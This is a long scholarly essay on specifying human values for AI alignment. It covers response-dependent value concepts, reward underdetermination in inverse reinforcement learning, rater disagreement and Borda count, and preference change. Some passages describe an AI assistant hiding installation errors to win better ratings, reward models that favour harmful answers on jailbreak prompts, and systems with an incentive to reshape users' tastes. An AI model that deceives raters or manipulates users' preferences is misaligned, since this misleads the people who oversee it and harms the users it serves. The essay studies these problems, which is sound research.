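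Bridgers's claim that people are definitionally accurate about human values comes closest to such an application. Replying to Charlie Steiner's objection, Bridgers distinguishes definitional accuracy from empirical accuracy, which people can lack when they are short of time, have little expertise or face the wrong incentives. In the schema, these are unfavourable conditions *C*. The claim leaves open whether a human value is whatever people would endorse in good conditions or whatever merits their endorsement. A designer needs to know which, because what she can learn from people's responses differs between the two.

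| Kind of concept | Example | What decides whether it applies | What response data supply | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent of responses | "ripe" | The state of the fruit | Evidence, which a good instrument could replace | A way to separate the state of the fruit from people's mistakes about it |
| Depends on the responses a thing produces | "delicious" | Whether certain people would enjoy the food in certain conditions | Samples of those people's enjoyment | A choice of people and conditions |
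| Depends on the responses a thing merits | "admirable", "fair" | Whether admiration or acceptance is fitting | A record of what people admire or accept | A standard for what deserves it |

The same ordinary word can describe either a property of an object or a person's response to it. A botanist may call a banana ripe because of its starch content, while a cook may mean only that she likes to eat bananas at that stage.

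For "ripe", a designer can sensibly stop the system from using information about the person who labels the fruit, which was one of the remedies for the strawberry problem, because ripeness is a property of the fruit. For "delicious", the same restriction would remove information the system needs, because how delicious a food is also depends on who tastes it. The soup with three chillies has a value of 10 for Ana and 4 for Ben, and nothing in the soup explains the difference.

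Currying lets a designer write Ana's function in terms of chillies alone, so a system could learn it without knowing anything about her mind. This works for chilli soup, but the function doesn't cover a fruit Ana has never tried, and many ways of extending it would fit her past ratings equally well. The correct extension is the one that matches how she would respond, so the system needs either to ask her or to have a good model of her. Arbital warned that a system barred from modelling its observer might learn a very complicated property of objects that amounts to "would fool this observer". For "delicious", the equivalent property is "would please this taster", which is what the designer wants. A designer who limits how complicated the concept may become will probably lose that property.

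Even when a value concept depends on a perceiver, the perceiver's ratings can be wrong. Ana tastes the soup, enjoys it and types in a number. The designer is trying to specify her enjoyment, which comes after the soup and before the number. If Ana types 1 when she means 10, or praises the soup to be polite to the cook, the system should discount the rating. Her enjoyment is a latent variable that the system has to infer, and it may learn to predict what she types instead. It could also give her a drug that makes everything taste wonderful. A complete specification of "delicious" would therefore have to require that she taste the food herself in her normal state, and someone would have to define that state.

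"Admirable" raises a further difficulty. Suppose 900 out of 1,000 people surveyed admire a businessman for his gifts to hospitals. It then comes out that he stole the money, and 700 of them change their minds. The correction helps, because their admiration rested on a false belief. The other 200 already knew about the theft or don't care about it, and they admire his nerve. Most of us would say that these 200 people are wrong about him, and they would say the same of us. If "admirable" worked like "delicious", we could say only that he is admirable to them. More survey responses would give a more exact count of each side, but they wouldn't show which side is right.

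Kim (2018), in *Mimetic vs Anchored Value Alignment in Artificial Intelligence*, warns designers against the naturalistic fallacy, which here means concluding that something is valuable because people value it. Kim sees more promise in "anchored" methods, which tie alignment to normative concepts of intrinsic value, than in "mimetic" ones, which imitate people's values. An anchor would supply what the last row of the table lacks, but somebody has to choose it, and people who disagree about the businessman are likely to disagree about the anchor too.

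A designer could ask people directly whether the businessman deserves admiration, and why. Their answers would be better data than a count of admirers. If someone answers that generosity with other people's money isn't generosity, a system could apply that reason to cases nobody has rated. It could also detect conflicts between a person's verdicts and her reasons. But the answers are still opinions about merit, and a whole population can share a mistaken one. McDowell himself makes this point when he says that our conception of what is valuable is a work in progress.

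Theories like Lewis's close the gap. They hold that to be admirable is just to be what certain people would admire in ideal conditions, so "admirable" belongs in the same row as "delicious" with a more demanding *C*. A newer version of the encyclopedia's entry classifies such theories as subjectivist, because they explain value entirely by responses that meet non-normative criteria. Smith's later work can also fit this description. In his short version, Smith (2009) says that to judge something desirable is to believe that one would want it if one were fully rational. If a designer could describe full rationality without evaluative terms, a system could in principle predict what people would want if they were fully rational. Otherwise, the designer would still have to answer an evaluative question in order to describe the conditions.

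According to the same entry, whose response counts as fitting depends on the concept. Anyone can fittingly be in awe of something awesome, but a shameful act calls for shame only from the person who did it, or perhaps from those close to them. "Shameful" therefore involves a particular person's response, as "delicious" does, but that person's actual feelings don't determine whether the act was shameful. A thief who feels no shame has still done something shameful. So a concept doesn't belong in the "delicious" row just because the data come from the right person.

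### The realist reply

Realists think this gives human responses too much importance. A sailor who gets no vitamin C will develop scurvy whatever he thinks of oranges, and people found the cure by trying different foods on sick sailors, not by asking sailors what they wanted. Some realists hold that human flourishing as a whole is like this. They argue that the effects of friendship, useful work and control over one's own life are facts that people can discover through medicine, psychology and history. Values would then belong in the "ripe" row, and people's responses would be one source of evidence among several.

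Realism has advantages for AI alignment. If it is true, a system could not make someone's life go well just by persuading her to lower her standards, so it would gain nothing by changing people's tastes. Realists can also easily explain how a whole society can be wrong about slavery. And they can object that anyone who prefers idealised responses to actual ones, such as what people would want if they were wiser, needs to explain what wisdom is without appealing to another preference.

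Opponents of realism can point out that what is good for us depends on what we are like. The older entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes hypothetical wolves that are solitary but rational, which would have no use for the friendship of other wolves and no reason to admire loyalty. A realist can accept this example, because a diet of eucalyptus leaves is good for a koala and useless to a wolf whatever anyone thinks. The example shows that value depends on a creature's nature, but not that it depends on the creature's responses.

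A better test case is a monk who lives in silence, is healthy, and would still choose silence after years of trying the alternatives. A realist may say that he is worse off without friendship, but his body shows no equivalent of scurvy to support this, and his considered response counts against it. It is also hard to see how a job could be meaningful to someone who has found it pointless for forty years. Flourishing seems to include some things that are good for a person whatever their response, as vitamin C is, and others to which their response is essential. These things also have to be weighed against each other. Doctors can estimate how many years of life a mountaineer risks, but they have no measure of what those years are worth compared with the climbing.

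Realists don't need to be right about every such concept, and few would deny that "delicious" depends on the taster. Their case is strongest for health. For "admirable" and "fair", McDowell offers much of what they want without making values independent of us. He holds that some ethical claims are simply true, not just true for someone, and that a person can be right and still fail to convince everyone else. A designer who accepts full realism also faces the problems of the evidential reading, because her system has to infer the facts about flourishing from data that people produced.

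### Situated values

Other critics think that a perceiver is not enough to fix the meaning of a value. In *Nothing Comes Without Its World*, Arzberger, Buijsman and colleagues (2024) draw on feminist epistemology, which studies how people's social position affects what they know. They argue that values are situated. A situation includes the user, the AI system and the context, and covers everything from the user's mood to their religion. They say it may be impossible to define a value before a particular situation arises.

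They describe three ways in which values vary:

- People interpret a value differently. One conception of fairness, from John Rawls, favours the distribution that makes the worst-off people as well off as possible. Another, from Aristotle, requires us to treat like cases alike.
- The same value requires different actions. A lender who wants to protect the worst-off should take particular care not to approve loans that people can't repay, while a hospital with the same aim should worry more about missed diagnoses.
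- People rank values differently. Organisations that agree on what hate speech is may disagree about how much free speech to give up in order to reduce it.

The lender and the hospital are weak evidence that the meaning of fairness varies. Both apply Rawls's rule, and they get different results because the facts differ. Yudkowsky makes a similar point about Hilary Putnam's Twin Earth, a planet just like ours except that the clear liquid in its rivers is a substance called XYZ instead of H2O. If "water" means whatever that liquid is, the concept is the same on both planets but refers to a different substance on each. If "water" means H2O, there is no water on Twin Earth. Likewise, a system can learn one concept of fairness that takes the situation as an input. Its designers can then specify the concept in advance, even though they can't foresee what it will require.

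The disagreement between Rawls's and Aristotle's conceptions of fairness is more serious. Suppose two people with identical finances apply for a loan, and one comes from a much poorer district. Rawls's rule might favour easier terms for the poorer district if that would help the worst-off, while Aristotle's principle seems to require the same terms for both. Raters who all say they want fairness could therefore give the same decision opposite ratings. If the designers average the ratings, the result may match neither conception, as with Ana's and Ben's soup.

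Arzberger and colleagues propose that annotators record the situation they have in mind and the values behind their judgements, and that systems adapt to users' situations during use. This would restore much of the information lost by pooling ratings. It would also take a lot of work, because they say a situation involves a nearly infinite number of factors. However, they expect many situations to have enough in common for designers to treat them together. They also say that situated values rest on some normative basis, such as act utilitarianism. But act utilitarianism judges actions in every situation by the same standard, total happiness, so at least one value in their scheme would not be situated.

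In their example of hate speech, some people read the statement that immigrants are to blame for all our problems as hate speech, while others read it as a legitimate political opinion. A fuller description of the speaker, the audience and the country may bring some of them to agree. The rest will know exactly what happened and still disagree about whether the statement deserves condemnation.

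## Do the data single out one set of values?

Several sets of values may fit the data equally well, even when a designer has settled what her data represent and can collect as much as she likes. This is called underdetermination. More or better data remove some of its causes, but one remains even if the system can predict everything a person will ever do.

### Different rewards, same behaviour

Ng and Russell pointed out in 2000 that inverse reinforcement learning is ambiguous even if people plan perfectly. The simplest reward function that fits any behaviour assigns zero to everything. If nothing matters to a driver, every route is equally good, so whichever one she takes is optimal.

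Other examples are less obvious. Suppose Ana can walk to work through a park, which costs her 1 to reach the park and 1 to get from there to the office, or along a main road at a total cost of 3. She takes the park, because −2 is better than −3. Now add 10 to her reward for entering the park and subtract 10 for leaving it. The two steps are worth 9 and −11, which still add up to −2, so she behaves exactly as before. This trick is called potential shaping. It replaces the reward *R* for taking action *a* in state *s* and ending up in state *s′* with

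*R*(*s*, *a*, *s′*) + γΦ(*s′*) − Φ(*s*)

Here Φ can be almost any function of the state, and the discount factor γ makes later rewards count for less when it is below 1. In Ana's case γ is 1, and Φ is 10 for the park and 0 elsewhere. A system will recommend the park on either set of rewards, but the 9 does not measure how much Ana enjoys arriving there.

In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) worked out which differences between reward functions each kind of data cannot reveal, even with unlimited data and a correct model of people's errors. Behaviour that follows the Boltzmann formula is the same for reward functions that differ only by potential shaping. It also reveals only the average reward of an action whose result depends on chance. Suppose a ferry is on time on half of all days, and Ana's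 choices show that a crossing is worth 5 to her on average. An on-time crossing could be worth 10 and a late one 0, but values of 0 and 10, or 100 and −90, would fit her choices equally well.

This becomes dangerous when a system learns in one place and acts in another. At a port where the ferry is always late, a crossing is worth 0, 10 or −90, depending on the version. Skalse and colleagues prove that if an action's results have different probabilities in the new environment, the learned reward for that action could be anything. The proof assumes that rewards can depend on what happens after the action, as in the ferry example. Data from several environments can help. If Ana also uses a second ferry that is on time 80% of the time, and a crossing on it is worth 8 to her, only the values 10 for an on-time crossing and 0 for a late one fit both ferries.

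Comparisons can identify values more directly, because a rater can see the outcome, such as whether a ferry was late. In theory, comparing short stretches of behaviour reveals the reward of every step that can occur. This depends on raters making mistakes, because the Bradley-Terry model uses how often they pick the worse option to estimate how much worse it is. But real mistakes may not follow the model's formula, in which case the estimates are wrong.

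Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, compare inverse reinforcement learning with a branch of econometrics that also infers preferences from sequences of decisions, and find the same ambiguity in both. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) attributes the ambiguity to the model rather than to any method of estimation. Both fields get a unique answer by adding an assumption. Economists, for example, often assume that the reward of one option is zero in every state, and behaviour alone can't show whether this is true.

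### Three explanations of one dessert

The ambiguity is much worse if people may plan badly. Suppose Ana takes cake instead of fruit after dinner. Here are three explanations:

| How Ana chooses | Value of cake to her | Value of fruit to her | What she takes | What a helpful system would bring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| She takes the best option | 1 | 0 | Cake | Cake |
| She takes the worst option | −1 | 0 | Cake | Fruit |
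| She takes cake by reflex | 0 | 0 | Cake | Either |

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) show in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that any reward function is compatible with any behaviour, given a suitable "planner", their word for whatever turns a person's rewards into actions. Watching Ana for longer doesn't help, because the three explanations can all be extended to cover everything she would do in any situation. The proof already assumes that the system knows her behaviour perfectly.

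The possible harm is also large. Regret is how far a system falls short of the best it could have done for a person. If any reward function might be the true one, then whatever the system does, its regret under at least one of them is at least half the maximum possible.

Nobody would seriously believe that Ana always takes the worst option. Scientists usually dismiss contrived explanations by preferring simpler ones, a rule known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it, and argue that the rule fails here:

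1. Any planner and reward that together reproduce Ana's behaviour are enough to compute that behaviour. They therefore can't be much simpler than the shortest program for the behaviour itself.
2. A programmer can turn that shortest program into a contrived explanation with a few extra lines. For the reflex, the planner just runs the program. For the rational agent, the reward is 1 for whatever the program prescribes and 0 for everything else, and the planner takes the highest reward. Two minus signs turn this into the anti-rational agent.
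3. All three contrived explanations are therefore about as simple as an explanation can be.
4. A friend might explain that Ana wants to eat less sugar but gives in when there is cake on the table. This explanation also has to specify which of her choices are mistakes and how bad they are, so it is probably longer.

The fourth step is the weakest, and Armstrong and Mindermann offer it as a conjecture. An explanation can be complicated and still be the shortest one available. If Ana's brain really contains wants and a flawed way of pursuing them, the friend's explanation might be the shortest program for her behaviour. Similarly, someone could propose a "law" of physics that lists everything that happens, but the real laws are far shorter than the list. This is a good objection to the fourth step, but the method still fails even if the friend's explanation is the shortest, because reversing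 the signs of both planner and reward gives an explanation of nearly the same length in which Ana wants the opposite.

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that a system needs normative assumptions about what people want or how rational they are, and that it can't derive these assumptions from observation alone. Assuming that people usually do better than chance at getting what they want would rule out the anti-rational Ana. Designers could rule out the other two contrived explanations by hand, but mixtures would remain, such as an Ana who acts by reflex in half of all situations and maximises a contrived reward in the rest.

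Armstrong (2020), in *Learning human preferences*, considers how many such assumptions a system would need. In his optimistic scenario, programmers label a few examples of preferences, beliefs and biases, and the system learns enough from them to interpret psychology papers, novels and everything else people have written about what they want. Without the labels, it could treat all that writing as more behaviour to predict rather than as evidence of people's preferences.

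In his pessimistic scenario, a few labels are not enough because some biases resemble preferences too closely. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. Most of us would call that a mistake, but paying more for chocolate after thinking of a high number has much the same form as paying more for it when hungry. Current language models give some support to the optimistic scenario, since they have learned from human writing to distinguish mistakes from preferences in everyday cases. It is harder to say how well they would do in cases where people disagree.

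Data about people's brains might also help identify their values. In another of Armstrong and Mindermann's examples, Alice calls Bob's bet at poker. She may want his money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter him by losing, and have guessed from his confidence that he holds the better hand. Her call fits both explanations, but someone who could follow the steps in her brain could tell whether she was reasoning from the cards or from Bob's manner, provided they already knew which brain states represented the cards.

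### When people and systems use different concepts

A system may also misjudge what people want because they understand a situation differently from the system. Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023), in *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment*, give the example of a woman who prefers the coffee at a bakery. The bakery is in a courtyard, and the only way in is through an unlocked building. She doesn't realise she can walk through the building, so she buys coffee from a fast-food restaurant. An observer who assumes she knows about this route will conclude that she prefers fast food.

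The team turned this example into mazes, each with a pink goal, a yellow goal and several solid blocks. Some blocks had lighter cells, called notches, that a walker could pass through. Some simulated walkers understood notches, while others went around the whole block. One algorithm inferred only which goal a walker preferred, and another also inferred whether the walker understood notches. The hardest case was a walker who preferred pink but didn't understand notches. She reached the pink goal in one of three mazes and settled for yellow in the other two. The first algorithm confidently concluded that she preferred yellow, while the second correctly inferred that she preferred pink.

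The researchers then showed the same walks to 100 people. In the three easier cases, 98% or 99% identified the walker's preferred goal, and in the hardest case 70% did. Their answers correlated more closely with the second algorithm's (0.97) than with the first's (0.76), though each correlation is based on only four cases.

The researchers also helped the participants by telling them that walkers always choose their favourite goal if they think they can reach it, and that some walkers overlook notches. This information describes what Armstrong and Mindermann call the planner. The researchers gave the second algorithm similar help by building in notches as the one thing a walker might not understand. Rane and colleagues acknowledge that real situations have countless more features. The woman looking for coffee might also be wrong about the bakery's opening hours or prices.

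The team gives an upper limit on how much performance a system can lose by ignoring such misunderstandings, and this limit rises as the system plans further ahead. The limit is proportional to γ/(1 − γ)², where γ is again the discount factor. This expression equals 90 when γ is 0.9 and 9,900 when γ is 0.99.

The person can also have a concept that the system lacks. If a villager avoids a grove because it is sacred, a system without the concept of sacredness may infer that she dislikes trees. This is harder to fix than the maze problem, because the system can't infer an explanation it can't represent.

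### When raters see only part of what happened

Even raters who share the system's concepts can misjudge what they haven't seen. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, analyse an AI assistant that installs software and can hide error messages from the user. A user who sees no error can't tell whether the assistant never attempted the installation or hid a failed one.

Suppose she values a failed installation at −5 and an untouched computer at 0. If she sees an error, she rates the result −5. If she sees none but thinks there is a 10% chance of a hidden failure, she rates it 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × (−5) = −0.5. Hiding the failure therefore raises the rating by 4.5 points without improving her computer.

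When raters see everything that happens and their errors follow the Boltzmann formula, enough comparisons determine the best behaviour. When they see only part of it, ordinary RLHF selects the behaviour that looks best to them. Lang and colleagues prove that if this behaviour is not actually the best, the system is making results look better than they are, sacrificing real performance to make a good impression (for example, by filling its log with unnecessary detail to reassure the user), or both.

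A designer can partly correct for this if she knows what raters believe. If the user suspects a hidden failure 10% of the time, a system with that information can treat −0.5 as an average of two outcomes instead of the value of either. Sometimes this is enough to recover the user's values up to an added constant. In other cases, as with Ana's ferry choices, only averages can be recovered, and Lang and colleagues show that the remaining ambiguity can allow arbitrarily bad results.

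The user's beliefs are hard to discover. A rating of −0.5 could mean the user believed there was a 10% chance of losing 5, or a 50% chance of losing 1. Showing raters more of what happened avoids some of this guesswork, which is probably part of why the television experiment with hindsight feedback worked.

### Outcomes that nobody has chosen or rated

People will never choose or rate most of what a capable AI system could bring about. Paul de Font-Reaulx calls this the value generalisation problem. In *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025), he gives the example that he values not having a scorpion in his bedroom, although he has never had to run away from one. Music services can predict whether someone will like an unfamiliar band from the habits of similar listeners. But this approach has no data to draw on when an outcome has no precedent, such as a new kind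 of catastrophe.

His solution is to infer values from other values. He is confident that Emmanuel Macron's cousin doesn't want a scorpion in the bedroom either, because the cousin presumably wants to stay healthy. In general, people value many things as means to other things, and he proposes a formula for this:

*V*(*o*) = *r*(*o*) + the sum of Impact(*o*, *x*) over every outcome *x* that *o* affects

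Impact(*o*, *x*) = [*V*(*x*)P(*x*|*o*) + *V*(¬*x*)P(¬*x*|*o*)] − [*V*(*x*)P(*x*|¬*o*) + *V*(¬*x*)P(¬*x*|¬*o*)]

*V*(*o*) is the total value of outcome *o* to a person, and *r*(*o*) is the value *o* has for its own sake. P(*x*|*o*) is how likely she thinks *x* is if *o* happens, and ¬ means "not". So the impact is the expected value of what follows if *o* happens, minus the expected value of what follows if it doesn't.

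In de Font-Reaulx's example, Miriam gets a flu vaccine. Suppose flu is worth −100 to her and no flu is worth 0. She thinks her risk of flu is 4% with the vaccine and 10% without it. The vaccine's impact is (−100 × 0.04) − (−100 × 0.10) = 6. If a sore arm makes *r*(vaccinated) equal to −1, vaccination is worth 5 to her in total.

A system that has all this information can predict her choices in situations it has never observed. If a new nasal spray cut her risk to 2% without any pain, it would be worth 8 to her, so she should prefer it. If she learned that she was already immune, the vaccine would be worth −1 and she should decline it. A utility function that records only the total of 5 supports neither prediction, because it doesn't include her reasons.

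This improves on treating each value as a separate fact, but the earlier ambiguity remains. Miriam's choice would look the same if flu were worth −50 to her and she thought the vaccine cut her risk by 12 percentage points instead of 6. The method must also assume that she pursues her goals fairly rationally. And when a desire depends on a false belief, such as a smoker's belief that smoking is harmless, the formula correctly predicts the desire but does not determine whether a system should satisfy it, a question de Font-Reaulx leaves open.

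The method works best for things people want as a means to something else. It works less well for predicting whether Ana will enjoy a fruit she has never tasted, because that depends mostly on *r*(*o*), which may be hard to infer from her other values.

### Is there one set of values to find?

A more radical view is that the single set of values designers are looking for doesn't exist. A person is a physical system, and saying that she wants something is a useful, abstract way to describe that system. Several such descriptions may predict her behaviour equally well but differ on what she wants. On this view, there may be no fact about whether eating the cake satisfied Ana's real preference or was a failure of self-control.

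Armstrong and Mindermann cite findings that fit this view. In one study, Americans and Indians gave systematically different explanations of the same behaviour. In another, some people changed their minds about which choice was rational after hearing an argument for the alternative. These findings support the view but don't prove it, since people can disagree about a question that has a right answer. Armstrong rejects the conclusion that we can't know anything about preferences.

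In practice, a system often doesn't need to identify one set of values. Skalse and colleagues point out that ambiguity is harmless when every reward function that fits the data leads to the same decision. For Google Maps, according to Rawat and Rust, researchers used inverse reinforcement learning on 110 million trips to estimate travellers' route preferences, and improved the quality of recommended routes by 16–24%. The system doesn't need to determine whether drivers avoid a steep hill to save fuel or because it frightens them. But if everyone switched to cars that used no extra fuel on hills, the best route would depend on which explanation was correct.

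This reply is convincing for familiar decisions, but it too depends on normative assumptions. Whether Ana loves cake or is trying to resist it, she doesn't want a system to set fire to her kitchen. But if she is anti-rational and acts against her own preferences, her lifelong care to avoid fires implies that she wants one. The candidates agree only after someone has excluded this interpretation. Even then, they will probably agree less often as a system becomes more capable, because it will have options unlike anything in the data.

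Preferentists can exclude the anti-rational Ana by defining what she prefers as what she chooses, so that she can't have wanted the fruit. But then she can never choose wrongly, which a preferentist who counts only informed preferences can't accept. Whether something is delicious to Ana depends on what she enjoys, not what she chooses. Two explanations that agree about what she would enjoy in normal conditions also agree about what is delicious to her, so there is no further fact for a system to miss. But Ana might take the cake because she likes it, or take it and hate every bite. To tell these cases apart, a designer has to assume some link between what people enjoy and what they do or say.

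## Whose responses count, and at what time?

If a value depends on a perceiver, a specification has to name the perceiver, the time and the conditions. Suppose a designer could measure Ana's enjoyment directly, without inferring it from what she takes or types. The designer would know what is delicious to Ana today, but not what a canteen should cook for a hundred people, whether to plan for Ana's present tastes or next year's, or whether her response when she is tired counts as much as her response after a good night's sleep.

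### Pooling people who disagree

Developers who train one reward model on comparisons from many people rarely decide whose values should prevail when the raters disagree, but the training procedure still determines whose values do. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) worked out how this happens in *Distributional Preference Learning*. They use "hidden context" to mean anything that affects people's ratings but is not an input to the reward model, such as the rater's identity, the day of the week, a passing lapse of judgement, or the instructions the rater received.

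With hidden context, the Bradley-Terry model provably ranks options by their Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by the average share of comparisons it wins against the others. The proof assumes that data is unlimited and that every pair is equally likely to be compared.

Suppose a canteen can cook only one soup. Of its 100 customers, 60 like plain soup best, then mild, then hot. The other 40 like mild best, then hot, then plain.

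| Soup | Wins against plain | Wins against mild | Wins against hot | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Mild | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| Hot | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

The reward model will score mild soup highest, even though 60 of 100 customers prefer plain soup to both mild and hot. If the cook drops hot soup from the list, plain wins 60 to 40. The ranking of plain and mild therefore depends on whether hot soup is on the list, even though nobody likes it best. The ranking of two answers from a language model can similarly depend on which other answers the developers happened to show raters.

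Mild soup may still be the better choice. That depends on how much people enjoy each soup, which the comparisons don't reveal. Here are two possibilities, with enjoyment out of 10:

| | Plain | Mild | Hot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possibility 1: the 60 customers | 6 | 5 | 0 |
| Possibility 1: the 40 customers | 1 | 8 | 7 |
| Possibility 1: average | 4.0 | 6.2 | 2.8 |
| Possibility 2: the 60 customers | 10 | 1 | 0 |
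| Possibility 2: the 40 customers | 4 | 6 | 5 |
| Possibility 2: average | 7.6 | 3.0 | 2.0 |

Suppose every customer ranks the soups the same way in two cases, but the strength of their preferences differs. The comparisons are identical, yet mild soup has the higher average utility in one case and plain soup in the other. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no algorithm can always recover the ranking by average utility from such comparisons, however many it has. One person's hesitation between two options can show that she finds them about equally good. In pooled data, an even split could come from 100 people who hesitate or from two camps of 50 who are certain. Borda count does match the ranking by average utility in one important case, when people's disagreements are random and follow the same pattern for every option.

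The harm is easier to see in Siththaranjan and colleagues' example of a chatbot that advises school students on applying to college. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Their ratings train the chatbot to mention it less. Low-income students then miss information they need to work out whether they can afford college, while the majority are spared only a small inconvenience. Borda count tends to give too little weight to strong preferences like those of the low-income students. Averaging would give these preferences more weight, but Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to whoever has the most extreme preferences could also be dangerous.

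Borda count also gives people a reason to lie. If the 60 customers who like plain soup claim to prefer hot to mild, mild soup's count falls from 70% to 40%, hot soup's rises to 50%, and plain soup wins with 60%. Annotators paid by the hour may not bother to do this, but members of a political movement might if they know that a chatbot learns from its users' ratings.

As a partial remedy, the team trained reward models that give each answa range of possible scores instead of one number. A wide range is a sign that hidden context matters. They tested the models on a data set from the AI company Anthropic in which raters chose the more helpful and honest answer in half the pairs and the less harmful answer in the other half. The models had no access to the criterion used for each pair. The team then measured how often each model scored a harmful answer higher than a safe one on "jailbreak" prompts,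 which are designed to trick a chatbot into misbehaving.

| Reward model | Prefers the harmful answer | Agrees with raters on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, helpfulness data only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Ordinary, harmlessness data only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Ordinary, both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Range of scores, both, judged by the low end | 13.4% | 66.2% |

Judging each answer by the low end of its range of scores nearly halved the jailbreak rate and lowered accuracy on helpfulness by two percentage points. This works because the range for an answer that is very helpful by one criterion and terrible by the other extends very low. But the method comes close to giving a veto to whoever dislikes an answer most, which seems right for instructions on making a weapon and much less so for a political opinion.

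Keeping the raters' names solved the problem of Ana's and Ben's soups, but it doesn't help with a shared park or a national medical policy. In those cases, someone has to choose between Borda count, averages, majorities and vetoes, and people who disagree about values may well disagree about that choice too.

### Fixed and shifting readings

Even a system that serves only Ana has more than one set of responses to consider, because hers change. Suppose she rates a quiet evening 7 out of 10 and an evening with a video feed 5, and the system chooses her evenings for a year. If it shows her the feed every night for a month, she comes to rate a quiet evening 4 and an evening with the feed 9.

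On the fixed reading, the system judges every situation by Ana's responses as they are now. On the shifting reading, it judges each situation by whatever responses she has in that situation. It could also judge the whole year by her responses at the end of it. If her ratings change all at once after 30 evenings, the totals are as follows:

| Plan for 365 evenings | Ratings now (fixed) | Ratings at the time (shifting) | Ratings at the end of the year |
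|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet evening every night | 2,555 | 2,555 | 2,555 |
| Video feed every night | 1,825 | 3,165 | 3,285 |

On the shifting reading, the feed loses 60 points in the first month and gains 2 points every evening after that, so the system recovers the loss within another month. The feed is worth showing only because it changes Ana, so the system has an incentive to change her.

The fixed reading removes this incentive, which is why Hibbard's 2015 design relies on people's present ratings. But it also blocks changes that most people would welcome. The same numbers could apply to string quartets in place of the feed and Ana's usual playlist in place of the quiet evening. She prefers the playlist now, but after a month of listening closely she would rate the quartets 9 and the playlist 4. On the fixed reading, the system never plays her a quartet, and even if she discovers quartets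 through a friend, it keeps playing the old playlist for the rest of her life.

Since the ratings in the two stories are the same, no objective based on ratings alone can favour the quartets and reject the feed. A designer who wants to treat them differently needs other information, such as how the change came about or what Ana thinks of it. The designer could ask Ana now how she would feel about coming to love quartets or the feed. Her answer would be useful, but she may be unable to imagine liking quartets, and a system can influence her opinions about change as well as her tastes.

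The better reading may also depend on the concept. The shifting reading seems correct for "delicious". If an illness leaves Ana unable to stand chillies, spicy soup is no longer delicious to her, and a system that follows her old ratings will serve her food she hates. Similarly, a pill that made her love sprouts would make sprouts delicious to her, whether or not anyone should have given it to her. Moral concepts seem to work differently. Arbital's *Extrapolated volition (normative moral theory)*, which sets out Yudkowsky's view, considers a pill that makes people think it is right to murder children. It would be a mistake to conclude that the pill is harmless because the murders would be right once people had taken it.

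Yudkowsky explains this by comparing rightness to a number. If there are six apples on a table, a pill that makes you count seven does not add an apple. On his view, "right" stands for the output of a fixed but very complicated function, which your mind approximates as it approximates counting. If a pill changed what you judged right, you would be following a different function, and the old one would still give the same answers. Some philosophers compare this to rigid designation, in which a term picks out the same thing in every possible situation, though Yudkowsky writes in *By Which It May Be Judged* that he doesn't see it that way.

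His version of the fixed reading allows for growth, because the function includes what Ana would come to value after learning more and hearing more arguments, as well as what she values today. If close listening only teaches her what was in the quartets all along, her present values may already favour them, just as someone who asks for orange juice already wants lemonade if the juice has run out. The difficulty is then deciding which changes count as learning. Arbital says the function must distinguish valid arguments from those that merely change our minds, and gives the example of a rotating spiral pattern that hacks the viewer's brain.

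Lewis was less comfortable with the fixed reading. In the symposium with Smith and colleagues, he worried that his theory comes close to making values depend on our dispositions. He thought that stipulating that "we" always means people as they actually are makes this worry harder to express but does not remove it, even though it seems to. If everyone had grown up to enjoy cruelty, they could have made the same stipulation about themselves and concluded that cruelty was valuable.

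The same problem arises for one person over time. Yudkowsky ties "right" to a person at a single moment, so Ana may mean different things by the word before and after the feed, and at each time she can apply the meaning fixed at that time. Fixing the standard protects it from a system that would otherwise change it, but gives no reason to fix it in January instead of December.

### When a system can change what it is scored on

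Micah Carroll and colleagues gave this problem a general form in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024). In ordinary reinforcement learning, one reward function applies throughout. In their model, the reward function depends on the person's cognitive state, which includes her tastes and beliefs, and each of the system's actions can change that state as well as the world. They compared eight possible objectives. Three of them correspond to the columns of the table above, and the other five try to avoid their faults:

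- Maximise tonight's rating and ignore the future. The system then has no plan to change Ana, but it can still change her by accident. If she happened to rate the feed 7.1 tonight, it would show her the feed, and do so again tomorrow.
- Use the ratings Ana would have had at each point if the system had never acted. This requires a prediction that nobody can check, and if she would have become hooked on another company's feed, the system would adopt the tastes that feed gave her.
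- Use her ratings at the time, but forbid any action that moves them off the course they would have taken without the system. This rules out the feed and the music lessons alike.
- Choose one version of Ana as the authority. The system can then help her towards that version's values, but somebody has to choose the version.
- Act only when every relevant version of Ana would prefer the result to leaving her alone. Both the feed and the quartets fail this test, since she now prefers what she has, and so would many other useful actions.

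Carroll and colleagues concluded that all eight objectives either risk undesirable influence or are too cautious, and that there may be no straightforward solution. This doesn't rule out other objectives, but the two stories about Ana suggest that any successful one will need more than a record of how much she liked things and when.

Two of the proposals also assume that Ana's preferences have a natural course, which the system either leaves alone or disturbs. *Constructive Alignment* collects evidence that makes this doubtful. People often come to value an option more because they chose it, especially if they were unsure beforehand. Hunger and poverty shift their choices towards immediate relief. They favour a medical treatment more when a doctor describes its results as survival rates instead of death rates, even though the probabilities are the same. Even asking Ana to rate her evenings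 may affect what she wants. If she has no settled preference when the system asks, the system has no unaffected preference to preserve.

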